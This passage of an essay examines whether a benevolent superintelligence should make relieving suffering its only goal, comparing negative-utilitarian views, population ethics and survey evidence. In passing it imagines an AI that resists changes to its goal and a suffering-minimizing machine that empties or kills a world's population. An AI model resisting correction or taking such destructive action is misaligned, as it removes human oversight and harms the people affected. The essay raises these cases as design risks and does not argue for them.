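# Should a benevolent superintelligence make relieving all suffering its only priority?

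## What would it mean for relieving suffering to be the only goal?

In *Back to the Future*, Alexey Turchin, who writes about life extension and the far future of artificial intelligence, proposes that a benevolent superintelligence could one day rescue every mind that suffers, past or future. It would make many copies of a sufferer's next moment of experience, without the pain, and could do this even for people and animals who died long ago. Turchin asks only that the goals of a future world-governing AI include such a rescue. On a stricter moral view, suffering matters more than any amount of happiness, so perhaps relieving it should be the AI's only goal.

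### The terms

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds at practically everything, from scientific creativity to social skill. A chess computer doesn't qualify because it is good at only one thing. A corporation can do things no single person can, but it doesn't qualify either because it is too loosely organized to count as one intellect. The definition doesn't specify a superintelligence's motives. Bostrom thinks it perfectly possible for one to have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as it can, and to resist any attempt to change that goal.

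The word "benevolent" implies concern for others' good but leaves open what that good is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* separates benevolence, a character trait that inclines someone to help others, from beneficence, the helping itself. Bostrom describes benevolence in machines as a top goal of friendliness, with a significant share of the benefits going to all humans and probably to many other sentient creatures. Turchin uses the word for an AI that takes a real interest in human wellbeing. One benevolent mind might think the best it can do for people is to free them from pain, while another might think it should fill their lives with joy, and they would act very differently.

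How much the goal would require depends on how broadly "suffering" is defined. Contestabile (2016), in *Why I'm (Not) a Negative Utilitarian*, uses the word for every degree of feeling bad, including discontentment. Knutsson and Vinding, in an introduction to ethical views that put suffering first, are mainly concerned with severe suffering, such as that of a person whose whole family has just been murdered. Turchin's focus is the narrowest of the three. He is concerned with "unbearable" pain, which he defines as a mix of intensity, duration and expected endlessness that would lead a person rationally to choose suicide. This definition includes burning alive but excludes childbirth, a night of toothache and most headaches.

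If the aim is to have as little suffering as possible, preventing an hour of pain does as much good as ending one, although the word "relieving" suggests somebody who is already in pain. One way to prevent a being's pain is for that being never to exist, so the goal raises questions in population ethics, which Simon Knutsson describes as the part of ethics that deals with the number of beings, their welfare and their identities. Its core is population axiology. Hilary Greaves's *Population axiology* defines this as the study of when one state of affairs is better than another, where the two differ in which people, or how many, ever live. Most everyday decisions can ignore such comparisons, but a superintelligence able to fill or empty whole planets could hardly avoid them.

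### Very important, first in line, or all that counts

People who say that suffering should have priority may mean any of three things, and the differences are large.

People who say that relieving suffering should be the only goal may mean that suffering is very important. Hardly anyone denies this, and it is compatible with giving happiness full weight in theory. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Toby Ord points out that someone who values happiness and suffering equally can still believe that effort spent relieving suffering does more good in many common cases. Ord firmly opposes the stronger views but finds this position perfectly reasonable.

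Making the relief of suffering the only priority may mean that suffering comes first and everything else only breaks ties. Philosophers call this lexical priority because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Happiness still has value on this view, but no amount of it can make up for even slight extra suffering.

Or they may mean that suffering is all that counts, so that happiness has no value except where it happens to reduce somebody's suffering.

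A case from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, which Knutsson and Vinding quote, shows how far "very important" is from the other two. Suppose the choice is between creating nothing and creating a world where billions of people are ecstatically happy and one person has a brief toothache. Someone who merely thinks suffering very important will create the happy world. Someone who gives it lexical priority has to create nothing, and so does someone who thinks that only suffering counts. (Hurka calls that result absurd. Knutsson and Vinding are not persuaded that it refutes anything.)

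Lexical priority differs from the claim that only suffering counts when two futures contain equal suffering. Ord imagines a utopia with no suffering that is about to lose nearly all its happiness, leaving its people only muzak and potatoes to enjoy. They won't suffer from the loss. If only suffering counts, it makes no difference whether anyone saves the utopia. Under lexical priority, it should be saved, because the two futures tie on suffering and happiness breaks the tie. Ord expects that this case would move almost everyone drawn to the view that only suffering counts at least as far as lexical priority.

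A superintelligence that gives relieving suffering lexical priority would use happiness only to break ties between outcomes with equal suffering. Two large worlds will almost never contain exactly the same amount of suffering, so as long as the machine can still reduce the total, it will act just like a machine for which happiness counts for nothing. Their behavior would differ if suffering reached zero, which would happen late, if ever. The machine with lexical priority would then try to increase joy, provided this caused no new pain, while the other would have nothing left to achieve. Strictly speaking, only the second machine has relieving suffering as its *only* goal.

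### Four ways to rank outcomes

Views that weigh suffering more heavily than happiness are usually called "negative utilitarianism". Ord traces the idea to Karl Popper, who wrote that one should demand "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. He traces the name to a reply by R. N. Smart. Ord's essay also supplied labels for the main variants. Knutsson (2016) calls the essay an inadequate place to learn about these views, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord’s “Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian”* argues that several of its claims are misleading. The labels are still useful, including to philosophers who disagree with Ord's verdict.

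Let *h* and *s* be the amounts of happiness and suffering in one life, both zero or greater. Let *H* and *S* be their totals over all the lives in a world.

**Classical utilitarianism** ranks worlds by *H* − *S*. Happiness and suffering count equally and the larger balance is better.

**The suffering-only view** ranks them by −*S*. The best world is the one with the least total suffering. Ord calls this absolute negative utilitarianism.

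**The weighted view** ranks outcomes by *H* − *wS*, where *H* is happiness, *S* is suffering, and *w* is a finite number above 1. Suffering counts for more, but enough happiness can still outweigh it.

**The threshold view** sets a line *T* and defines *E* as the sum of *s* − *T* over every life in which *s* is greater than *T*. The world with the smaller *E* is better. If two worlds have the same *E*, the one with the larger *H* − *S* is better.

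*The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) gives a more general definition of the threshold view. There is some extremely low level of lifetime welfare, *L*, such that adding one life at *L* to any population makes things worse, no matter how many lives worth living are added with it, or how good they are. This threshold applies to the welfare of a whole life, so a life with one terrible year and sixty splendid ones might stay above it. A threshold for suffering itself, like *T*, would count that year regardless of the rest.

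Three of the four formulas compare happiness with suffering, which requires a common unit, and Ord doubts that there is an obvious one. He considers two ways to define it. The first makes a unit of happiness the amount whose moral value equals the disvalue of a unit of suffering. But then the two count equally by definition, so *w* can only be 1 and the weighted view becomes the same as classical utilitarianism. The second measures each by how much it affects a person's own wellbeing. Contestabile is less worried because people regularly accept some suffering in exchange for some happiness, so they must be able to compare the two. An example can use the second method, where one unit of happiness is the amount that just makes up for one unit of suffering in the life of the person who has both.

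Suppose there are three worlds. World A has 1,000 people, each with 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. World B has 10 people, each with no happiness and 50 units of suffering. World C is empty. The threshold view's line is 40 units of suffering per life.

| | World A | World B | World C | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total happiness, *H* | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | |
| Total suffering, *S* | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | |
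| Classical: *H* − *S* | 99,000 | −500 | 0 | A, C, B |
| Suffering-only: −*S* | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | C, B, A |
| Threshold: *E*, then *H* − *S* | 0, then 99,000 | 100 | 0, then 0 | A, C, B |
| Weighted: *H* − *wS* | 100,000 − 1,000*w* | −500*w* | 0 | depends on *w* |

The suffering-only ranking may surprise even people who like the view. World B ranks above World A, even though only World B contains people who are badly off, because the thousand small pains in World A add up to twice as much suffering as the ten miserable lives in World B. The formula −*S* adds up all suffering, including pinpricks. Anyone concerned mainly with agony would want a different formula, and Knutsson and Vinding mention a version that aims above all to minimise extreme suffering.

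The threshold view agrees with classical utilitarianism in the table only because of the numbers chosen. If one of the miserable people from World B were moved into World A, the classical total for World A would fall from 99,000 to 98,950, still far above the empty world. On the threshold view, World A would now rank *below* the empty world, because one life has crossed the threshold and the happiness of the other thousand people no longer counts in the comparison. This is an instance of Mogensen's definition, with the empty world as *X* and the thousand happy people as *Y*.

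On the weighted view, the ranking depends on *w*. World A is worth 100,000 − 1,000*w*, so it is worse than the empty world once *w* is more than 100. World B is worth −500*w*, so it is better than World A once *w* is more than 200. The order is then C, B, A, as it is on the suffering-only view, but this match depends on the amounts of happiness and suffering in these particular worlds. With *w* at 200, World A would again be better than the empty world if each person in it had a little more than 200 units of happiness, whereas on the suffering-only view no amount of happiness would make it better.

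The phrase "suffering counts 200 times as much" is also ambiguous. The formula applies the weight to every bit of suffering in every life. Contestabile discusses another version, taken from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in which happiness and suffering count equally within a life and the extra weight falls only on lives that are negative overall. Every life in World A comes out at +99, so the extra weight never applies and World A ranks first however large *w* is. Contestabile prefers something close to this version because it lets people judge their own trade-offs, such as staying hungry to see the end of a good film. A machine designed to "weight suffering heavily" could empty World A or preserve it, depending on which version its designers meant.

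### Ranking outcomes and judging acts

Suppose the suffering-only ranking is correct and the empty world is better than World A. To conclude that a superintelligence in World A ought to kill the thousand people painlessly, we must also assume consequentialism, the view that the right act is always the one with the best outcome. Ord includes consequentialism in his definition of negative utilitarianism, so every negative utilitarian in his sense accepts both a ranking and this rule of action. Mogensen defines the threshold view only as a ranking of populations, which doesn't by itself imply what anyone should do, and there may be strong reasons to preserve humanity that have nothing to do with the ranking.

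Many moral views focus on suffering without making its relief the only goal. Knutsson and Vinding point out that a person can believe both that nothing has positive value and that it is wrong to destroy anything. Other views combine a duty to minimise suffering with rights that protect people's lives and autonomy. The philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson expressed the concern for suffering as a prohibition: nobody may benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if the result is someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. This rule overrides everything else in Ohlsson's system, and following it doesn't require adding up the world's suffering.

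According to Ord, Popper treated relieving suffering as one principle among several. When Smart drew out what minimising suffering would imply as a test of right action, Popper replied that he had meant it only as a rule of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny.

People can live with a ranking of worlds and a set of prohibitions that they have never fully reconciled. Bostrom suspects that many people have no identifiable top goal. But he also argues for building a superintelligence with an explicit one, and such a machine would judge each option by how well it served that goal. If the goal were to minimize total suffering, the machine would need no further premise to go from "the empty world is better" to "empty the world", because it was built to bring about whichever outcome contains the least suffering. Designers who accept the ranking but reject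 the killing would have to build in the prohibition too. A machine that obeyed it would have to leave the people of World A alive and look for another way to eliminate their 1,000 units of suffering.

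## Why might suffering matter more than everything else?

Designers should build the suffering-only ranking into a machine only if they have good reason to believe it. Classical utilitarianism seems a simpler place to start, since it treats happiness and suffering as equal and opposite. Epicurus and many Buddhist thinkers rejected that view long ago, as Magnus Vinding points out in his reply to Ord for the Center for Reducing Suffering. The modern debate mostly starts from a passage in Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945).

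### Popper's appeal for help

Popper denies that degrees of pain are just negative degrees of pleasure. He then makes two separate points. One concerns whom we should help, and it runs roughly like this:

1. A person who suffers makes a direct moral appeal for help.
2. A person who is doing well makes no similar appeal for more happiness.
3. Helping people who make such an appeal comes before helping people who don't.
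4. So relieving suffering comes before increasing happiness.

The first two premises are Popper's own, and the conclusion needs something like the third. Ord thinks the comparison between the two people mixes two differences. The sufferer is worse off, and would also get less pain rather than more joy. To separate these differences, suppose you could either spare a very happy and fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who would choose the wretched person, or who even hesitates, was probably responding at least partly to who was worse off in the original comparison. Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, would explain that response without giving suffering any special weight.

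This test is hard to run cleanly because cheering up wretched people usually makes them suffer less. The happiness would have to come in an hour that would otherwise have been neutral, and leave the bad hours as bad as before. Many people would probably still help the wretched person. That is awkward for the view that only suffering matters, which implies that we should spare the fortunate person the pain instead. It is much less awkward for someone whose concern is agony, because the pain in the example is minor.

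Surveys can have the same problem. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) asks people how valuable it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting points on a 0-to-10 scale. A preference for helping people at the bottom would fit Popper's view and prioritarianism equally well, because a one-point gain there could consist of less misery or more joy.

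Popper also says that pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure, and "especially not one man's pain by another man's ...". The thought seems to be that if Ann is in pain, Bob's pleasure does nothing for her. Vinding cites a case from the researcher Teo Ajantaival that shows why this view is attractive. Classical utilitarianism implies that creating any amount of extreme suffering would be a net benefit if it made enough very happy people even happier.

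But if Ann gets nothing from Bob's pleasure, she gets nothing from his relief either. A machine that minimizes total suffering will leave her in pain whenever that spares Bob and Carol more pain in total than she suffers, so she has the same complaint as before. If it's wrong to make one person suffer so that others gain, it's still wrong when the gain is relief. The objection counts against adding up suffering across people at all, so it can't support the goal of minimizing the total.

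Vinding disputes Ord's claim that Popper meant the principle only as a rule of thumb for policy. He replies that the passage comes from a note to one chapter and the policy principles from a note to another. He adds that Popper elsewhere calls the fight against suffering a duty, but caring for other people's happiness a privilege confined to close friends. Judging by the quotations he gives, Vinding has the stronger case. But he agrees with Ord that Popper was not a utilitarian, and on either reading tolerance is also one of Popper's principles. So even on Vinding's reading, Popper puts suffering first but doesn't treat it as the only thing that matters.

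### Equal intensity, unequal weight

The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld argued in a 1996 article, and again in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999), that suffering matters more morally than happiness. Relieving intense suffering lifts somebody from a bad state to a neutral one, while creating happiness of the same intensity and duration lifts somebody from a neutral state to a good one. If the two steps are the same size and the first still matters more, suffering must carry extra weight.

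This is a weaker claim than Popper's about outweighing, and it has more support. Vinding thinks more academic philosophers accept some asymmetry of this kind than accept strict symmetry. Knutsson (2016) points to what the philosopher James Griffin called the Weak Negative Doctrine, under which we have obligations both to eliminate suffering and to promote happiness, but the second obligation is weaker. Happiness still counts for something on all these views. Vinding places Mayerfeld's book close to the weighted view, and also among works that combine an asymmetry with other values that would forbid destroying the world.

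The argument is weakest in assuming that the two steps are the same size, because that requires a common unit for happiness and suffering, which Ord doubts exists. Benthamite proposes one in a short video. One unit of happiness would be the happiness of the happiest brain that can be built from a fixed number of elementary particles, and one unit of suffering would be the suffering of the brain that suffers most, built from the same number. These units give a definite meaning to the claim that it takes two units of happiness to outweigh one of suffering, but they don't establish that the two brains have equally intense experiences. If the suffering brain's experience is far more intense, a classical utilitarian will also give it more weight, because it contains more suffering than the other brain contains happiness. Knutsson adds that weighing happiness and suffering equally requires a common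 scale just as much as weighing them unequally does, so Ord's doubt is no reason to prefer classical utilitarianism.

Evolution may explain why the first step *seems* to matter more. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* (Contestabile, 2022) reports one possible reason: failing to avoid a harm can kill an animal, whereas failing to pursue a benefit is rarely as serious. This might have made the worst pains more intense than the greatest pleasures. In that case agony is worse than joy is good, and classical utilitarians can agree without changing their theory. Or it might have led us to overrate pains that are no more intense than our pleasures, which would make the intuition behind Mayerfeld's comparison less trustworthy. Neither possibility proves the intuition wrong, since evolution presumably also explains why people fear cliffs, which are dangerous. But the evolutionary explanation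 does make the felt urgency of pain weak evidence for any moral weight beyond the pain's intensity.

### Trading pain for joy within one life

Ord's main argument is against every view that gives suffering extra weight. People accept some suffering for other benefits when they go to the gym, sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time, or work hard to afford nicer food. On all the common theories of wellbeing, such trades can make a life better.

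Suppose that everyone in some world wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, measured by what each contributes to their own wellbeing. Each of them comes out 5 units ahead. On the weighted view the trade changes the value of the world by 10 − 5*w* per person, which is negative whenever *w* is above 2. With *w* at 3, each trade counts as a loss of 5, and a machine with that goal should prevent it, even though every person affected wants it and benefits from it. (For a smaller *w*, one only needs to choose different numbers.)

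Lexical priority does worse. Suppose someone in Ord's utopia pricks a thumb on a thorn while smelling a rose, and finds the scent well worth it. If the only way to prevent the prick were to reduce the whole utopia to muzak and potatoes, lexical priority would require doing so, even though everyone would be worse off, including the person spared the prick.

Knutsson replies that the everyday examples may involve no trade between suffering and happiness. A healthy person on a treadmill may never feel bad overall, so there may be no suffering to trade. Or people may be accepting some suffering now to avoid more later. Exercise helps prevent bad sleep and illness, and hard work can get somebody out of a job that ruins their back. Someone who leaves a film early because they are hungry may spend the evening frustrated at not knowing how it ended. Someone who cared only about minimizing their own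 suffering over an 80-year life might well have hobbies, read novels and listen to music.

That is a good reply to the examples, but it doesn't help with the trade of 5 for 10, which stipulates that the people really suffer and get only joy in return. Defenders of extra weight could insist that an outcome can be morally better even if it is worse for everyone in it, but that is hard to believe of a benevolent goal. They could instead say that suffering weighs more in a person's own wellbeing. Knutsson quotes the philosopher Stuart Rachels, who thinks one is better off with a neutral experience than with suffering and ecstasy for equal lengths of time. This removes the conflict with people's interests, but it does so by building the extra weight into the measure of wellbeing. The resulting view is classical utilitarianism, except that it takes more happiness to make up for the same suffering.

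The trades that people say they would make may be a poor guide when the suffering is extreme. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tradeoffs between good and bad parts of lives*, a list of research questions that its publisher now labels outdated, gives the example of accepting one day of torture for ten extra happy years. A person might agree to this at a computer and take it back under torture. Neither judgment seems reliable, because at the computer they don't know what the torture is like, and under torture they can hardly weigh ten happy years fairly. Ord's argument is therefore strongest for the mild and moderate pains that people know well. It is much weaker for extreme suffering, where the threshold view applies and where Mogensen's proof and Ord's argument from a scale of pains will matter more.

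### Making people happy and making happy people

"We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people," the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973. Few who like this slogan are also neutral about making miserable people. Together the two attitudes give the Asymmetry, on which there is a reason not to create a miserable life but no reason to create a happy one merely because it would be happy. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, describe one way to derive it:

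1. One outcome is better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for someone.
2. Coming into existence with a good life doesn't make a person better off than never existing.
3. Coming into existence with a bad life does make a person worse off than never existing.
4. So adding a bad life makes the world worse, and adding a good life doesn't make it better.

The second and third premises are in tension. If a miserable life can be worse for someone than never existing, it seems that a happy life can be better for someone than never existing. Caviola and colleagues note that the philosopher Jacob Nebel has found the combination significantly more defensible than it first appears. Still, treating the two kinds of life differently needs a justification, and if that justification is the feeling that misery matters more than joy, the argument is circular.

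Lukas Gloor and Adriano Mannino use a thought experiment in *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics*. A thousand beings live in misery on one planet, and another planet is empty. You can fly to the first and give its inhabitants the means to live happily, or fly to the second and bring a million happy beings into existence. Many people would help the thousand without much hesitation, although a classical utilitarian who weighs a million good lives against a thousand rescued ones would normally have to create the million.

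The miserable beings in this choice already exist and the happy ones don't, so a preference for helping the miserable could reflect concern for existing beings rather than for suffering as such. Two variations separate these motives. In the first, the thousand are content and you could make them blissful. Someone who would still fly to them, leaving the million uncreated, cares more about those who already exist than about suffering as such. Ord suspects that much of the sympathy for negative utilitarianism comes from this concern for existing beings, and he points to views on which adding happiness to existing lives has value but adding happy lives doesn't. In the second variation, nobody exists on either planet, and you can either prevent the creation of a thousand miserable beings or cause the creation of a million happy ones. Anyone who would prevent the misery is relying on the Asymmetry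 itself.

Someone can fully accept the Asymmetry without thinking that only suffering counts. According to the first half of Narveson's slogan, we should favour making people happy. A machine that followed the slogan would have no reason to fill empty planets with joyful beings, but it would have a reason to make contented people happier. On the suffering-only view, it would have neither reason.

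### Happiness as the absence of craving

Anyone defending the suffering-only view has to argue that joy is worth nothing in itself, even to the person who feels it. Gloor argues this in *Tranquilism* (2017). On his account, a moment of experience is bad for someone when it contains a craving for the moment to be different. A moment without such a craving is as good as it can be for that person. Intense joy and deep calm are both free of craving, so neither is better. Happiness is valuable when it removes craving, and calm would remove it equally well.

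Ajantaival's minimalist views have the same structure but leave open what the bad thing is. It might be pain, craving or some other disturbance, and the only way to make things better is to reduce it. Friendship, music and knowledge can still be very valuable on these views because of how much of it they relieve or prevent. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad defends a similar position. Knutsson quotes him as saying that only pain matters morally, and that pleasure counts only when being without it hurts.

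This gives the suffering-only view its best answer to the trade of 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness. If the people craved the happiness, getting it relieved them, and we should have counted that relief when adding up their suffering. If they didn't crave it, the happiness did them no good and the trade was a mistake. Ord anticipates this reply and calls it a crazy view about what is good for someone.

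One way to test tranquilism is to reverse it. Suppose a moment were good only if it contained something one would want to continue, and as bad as possible otherwise. Agony would then be no worse than dreamless sleep, since neither contains anything one would want to continue. We reject this because we know from experience what agony is like. But we also know what joy is like, and to most people it seems better than dreamless sleep just as directly as agony seems worse.

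A tranquilist could reply that calm seems to lack something only because, when we compare it with joy, we are usually in neither state and want the joy. A person who is actually calm feels that nothing is missing. This reply has some force, and it may explain why the muzak-and-potatoes world seems so much sadder to us than it would to its inhabitants. But tranquilism requires that joy would do the calm person no good, and that doesn't follow from her not missing it. A child who has never heard music doesn't miss it either, but most parents would still think they were giving the child something good by playing some.

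The account also defines suffering very broadly. A child who can't wait for tomorrow's birthday has a craving, so by Gloor's standard that moment is slightly worse than it could be. People drawn to the suffering-only view by cases like torture and burning alive may not want a machine that treats eager anticipation as a small defect to remove.

### What people say when asked

Ord wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson answers with a list that includes Clark Wolf, J. W. N. Watkins, Thomas Metzinger, Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist. The last two placed themselves in "the negative utilitarian family". The list refutes Ord's claim, but it gives less support to making the relief of suffering the only priority, because several of these philosophers want only to give suffering greater weight, and Watkins also thought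 that some things involving no suffering were bad.

Early evidence about the general public's views was striking but limited. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot in which the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people whether they would press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain. In one version, it would also give someone else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure, and in another it would give ten people a minute each. All 14 refused. When asked what would change their minds, nobody in the first version named less than 800 minutes of pleasure, and in the second all but one said that no number of people would be enough. But refusing to press a button may reflect a reluctance to hurt anyone, so it is weak evidence about which world is better.

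Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In the first group of studies, Americans recruited online imagined a world of 1,000 people, some happy and the rest unhappy, and said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better for the world to exist than not. Participants in study 1b saw a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss.

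| Study | Participants | What the happy people feel | What the unhappy people feel | Average share who must be happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 474 | Like falling in love | Like torture | 76% |
| 1b | 356 | Extreme happiness | Extreme suffering | 72% |
| 1b | | Mild happiness | Extreme suffering | 82% |
| 1b | | Extreme happiness | Mild suffering | 62% |
| 1b | | Mild happiness | Mild suffering | 65% |
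| 1c | 278 | Mild happiness | Mild suffering of exactly equal intensity | 62% |

The average answer in study 1a implies about three happy people for every unhappy one. Participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love, so in study 1c the researchers stipulated that the good and bad experiences were equally intense, meaning that an hour of each would together strike a typical person as exactly neutral. The average ratio fell to about 1.5 to 1. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants said 50% or 51%, the answers classical utilitarianism would predict.

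In studies 1a and 1c, some participants instead said what share of the *time* people with mixed lives would have to be happy. Their average answers, 75% and 60%, were almost the same as those for the share of people. Participants therefore seem to have wanted no more happiness to make up for another person's suffering than for suffering within the same life. Popper, by contrast, thought it especially wrong to weigh one person's pleasure against another's pain.

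Using 3 or 1.5 as the value of *w* would be a mistake. In study 1b, the average participant wanted 82 mildly happy people for every 18 in extreme suffering. If "mild" means 1 and "extreme" means 100, that world contains 82 units of happiness and 1,800 of suffering. A classical utilitarian, who weighs the two equally, would be more demanding and want about 99% of the people to be happy. With extreme happiness and mild suffering, a classical utilitarian would be satisfied with about 1%, but participants wanted 62%. Their answers changed in sensible directions, but by much less than this scale implies.

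The apparent extra weight of suffering disappeared when the researchers asked about adding one person. In study 2a, 157 participants rated the effect of the addition on a world of a million neutral people, using a seven-point scale where 4 meant no difference. Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08, and the distances from 4 did not differ significantly. Study 2b, with 369 participants, gave the same symmetric result whether the world started empty (5.64 for the happy person and 2.38 for the unhappy one) or held ten billion neutral people (4.74 and 3.14). On average, people thought that adding a happy person was good, contrary to the Asymmetry. Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of population ethics*, had asked about a couple deciding whether to have another child. As Caviola and colleagues summarize the results, nearly 75% thought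 both the child's possible happiness and its possible suffering were morally relevant, and only 15% thought that suffering alone was.

The extra weight on suffering reappeared in study 3a, in which 789 people chose between civilizations that differed only in size. Those who compared miserable civilizations favoured the smaller one more strongly than those who compared happy civilizations favoured the larger one. Those choosing between one billion and ten billion happy people even leaned slightly towards the smaller civilization.

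Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, finds the results apparently contradictory and thinks the researchers missed an explanation. According to David Reinstein's summary for the Unjournal, which commissions reviews of published research, Bruers suspects that the question's wording produced the pattern. Participants had to say when a world becomes overall *positive*. They might want a clear majority of happy people before calling a world positive, and an equally clear majority of unhappy people before calling it negative. Those two standards would be symmetric, and asking the question both ways would reveal this. A second, anonymous reviewer objects to presenting an average of very different moral positions as what "people believe", and notes that in one later study fewer than half of the participants could tell that two populations contained equal total happiness.

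Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none. The nearest recent work, *For Shorter or Poorer* (Decerf, Sterck and Hoy, 2025), surveyed 20,000 people in seven countries and found that they would spend no more than about two years in poverty to gain one more year of life. This can't settle how suffering compares with happiness, because people in poverty may be happy.

The wording matters even more in a pilot that Caviola's team ran with 172 people. Participants imagined a button that would create a new world containing 10 people who generally suffer, and said how many generally happy people the world would also need before they would push it. The median answer was 1,000, or 100 happy people for each suffering person. Contestabile suggests that people become more cautious when they feel responsible for the outcome. If so, the designers of a superintelligence might get a much higher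 ratio by asking "what would you create?" than "which world is better?"

Giving suffering modestly more weight than happiness can change which of the two is greater in the world today. Contestabile uses Gallup's worldwide poll, in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10, and treats scores below 5 as suffering and scores above 5 as happiness. With equal weights, happiness exceeds suffering by about 1.5 to 1, so giving suffering a weight of 1.5, about what study 1c suggests, makes the two almost equal. With weights between 1.5 and 3, depending on how low the score is, suffering makes up 58.6% of the total. The result also depends on treating a 4 as suffering. The philosopher William MacAskill puts the point at which life becomes worth living nearer 1 or 2, which would mean counting far fewer people as suffering.

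### Strong priority and sole priority

Mayerfeld's comparison is the best general support for giving suffering strong priority, as long as the extra weight doesn't just count pain's greater intensity twice. Popper's appeal for help also supports this priority, but mainly for people who are badly off, and prioritarians can explain much of its force. The Asymmetry supports the narrower claim that avoiding the creation of miserable lives should take priority over creating happy ones. The survey results are consistent with people giving suffering moderate extra weight on some questions and none on others, but they don't suggest that most people think happiness counts for nothing.

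Tranquilism and the minimalist views are the only arguments here that support making the relief of suffering the sole priority. To rely on them, the designers would have to be confident that joy is no better than calm, even for the person who feels it. If the designers were wrong, the superintelligence could remove all joy from the world without counting that as a loss.

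## Can enough happiness make up for extreme suffering?

Designers who think joy has some value can adopt the threshold view, which holds that happiness can make up for lesser suffering, but no amount of it can make up for the worst. Someone who would gladly prick a thumb to smell a rose may still think that nothing is worth a lifetime of torture. The view also avoids an awkward result of adding up every pain, however small.

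### Torture to prevent pinpricks

In *Against negative utilitarianism*, Gustafsson (2022) grants that many well-known objections to the suffering-only view have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism, so they don't help in choosing between the two. He therefore looks for a case that has no such counterpart.

Two possible outcomes involve the same people, who live equally long in both. In one, everybody has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person has a century of torture and everybody else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If a pinprick counts as 1 unit of suffering and the century of torture as a billion, then with two billion people the pinpricks add up to twice as much suffering as the torture. The torture outcome is therefore better on the suffering-only view. Using happiness to break ties doesn't change this, because the suffering totals aren't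 tied. Yet the blissful outcome is more equal, contains less torture, is better for whoever is worst off and seems far better for every person.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*, Vinding answers that many people who put suffering first don't add up pains in this way. If extreme suffering has lexical priority, a century of torture is worse than any number of pinpricks, so the blissful outcome is better. Vinding then removes the bliss, so that everyone has a neutral century ending in a minor pain. Given enough people, even classical utilitarianism then implies that the torture is better. He thinks it gets the original case right only by luck.

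He also has cases of his own against classical utilitarianism. Suppose everybody could have a century of feeling nothing good or bad. The alternative is a century of torture for one person, while everyone else has fifty years of torture, fifty years of equally intense pleasure and one extra moment of slight pleasure. For a classical utilitarian the two fifty-year stretches cancel out. With enough people, the extra moments then add up to more than the one person's century of torture, so the second outcome is better. Vinding thinks most people would much rather live in the first. He cites an informal survey of 99 people in which about 45% said they wouldn't endure a single minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years. (That is a small sample, and apparently more than half had a price.)

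Gustafsson discusses a milder version, in which slight pains and slight pleasures replace the years of torture and intense pleasure. He suggests that anyone who finds the classical verdict unintuitive may be imagining pleasures that are too weak to match the pains. Vinding objects that this assumes a slight pleasure can cancel a slight pain, which is the point in dispute.

Vinding's cases do count against classical utilitarianism, but they aren't quite parallel to Gustafsson's. In Vinding's cases, the torture leaves everyone except the one victim slightly better off by classical utilitarian standards. In Gustafsson's case, nobody seems to benefit, because the other people lose a century of bliss and avoid only a pinprick. Vinding replies that Epicureans and many Buddhists would consider a painless life better than a blissful life with one pinprick in it. This is again the tranquilist claim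 that joy does a person no good. Gustafsson's case therefore counts against the suffering-only view unless that claim is true, but it doesn't count against the threshold view either way.

### Omelas

In Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a city's great happiness depends on keeping a child locked in a small room, half-starved, alone and covered in sores. If anyone rescued the child, the city's happiness would end that day. All the citizens eventually learn this. Most come to accept it, but a few leave the city and never return.

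Many readers sympathise with those few. Mayerfeld, discussing William James's earlier version of the story, thinks this kind of reaction supports a threshold. If a whole city's happiness can't make up for one child's misery, perhaps no amount of happiness could.

Mogensen is not persuaded, because walking away doesn't help the child and so is hard to see as an attempt to make the world better. It makes more sense as a refusal to take part in a wrong. Readers may believe that nobody should use an innocent child as a means to other people's happiness, which is a belief about how to act rather than about which outcome is better. To separate the two, Mogensen imagines that the child lives in a far-off country and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her misery, except that the effort to rescue her would destroy that happiness. He no longer has the same reaction. Mayerfeld reports that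 he still has his intuition when nobody is using the victim, so the test gives different results for different people.

Vinding makes two objections in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen’s “The weight of suffering”*. First, the child's life is horrific but far from the worst suffering possible, so a defender of the threshold view could set the threshold at something much worse. Second, the altered story requires destroying a happy city, which a reader may oppose without thinking that happiness outweighs misery. Vinding would rather start with nobody in existence and ask whether to create both the city and the child. This version involves no destruction, but it makes the reader responsible for the child's misery, which may produce the same caution as the button in the pilot by Caviola's team.

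### Five assumptions

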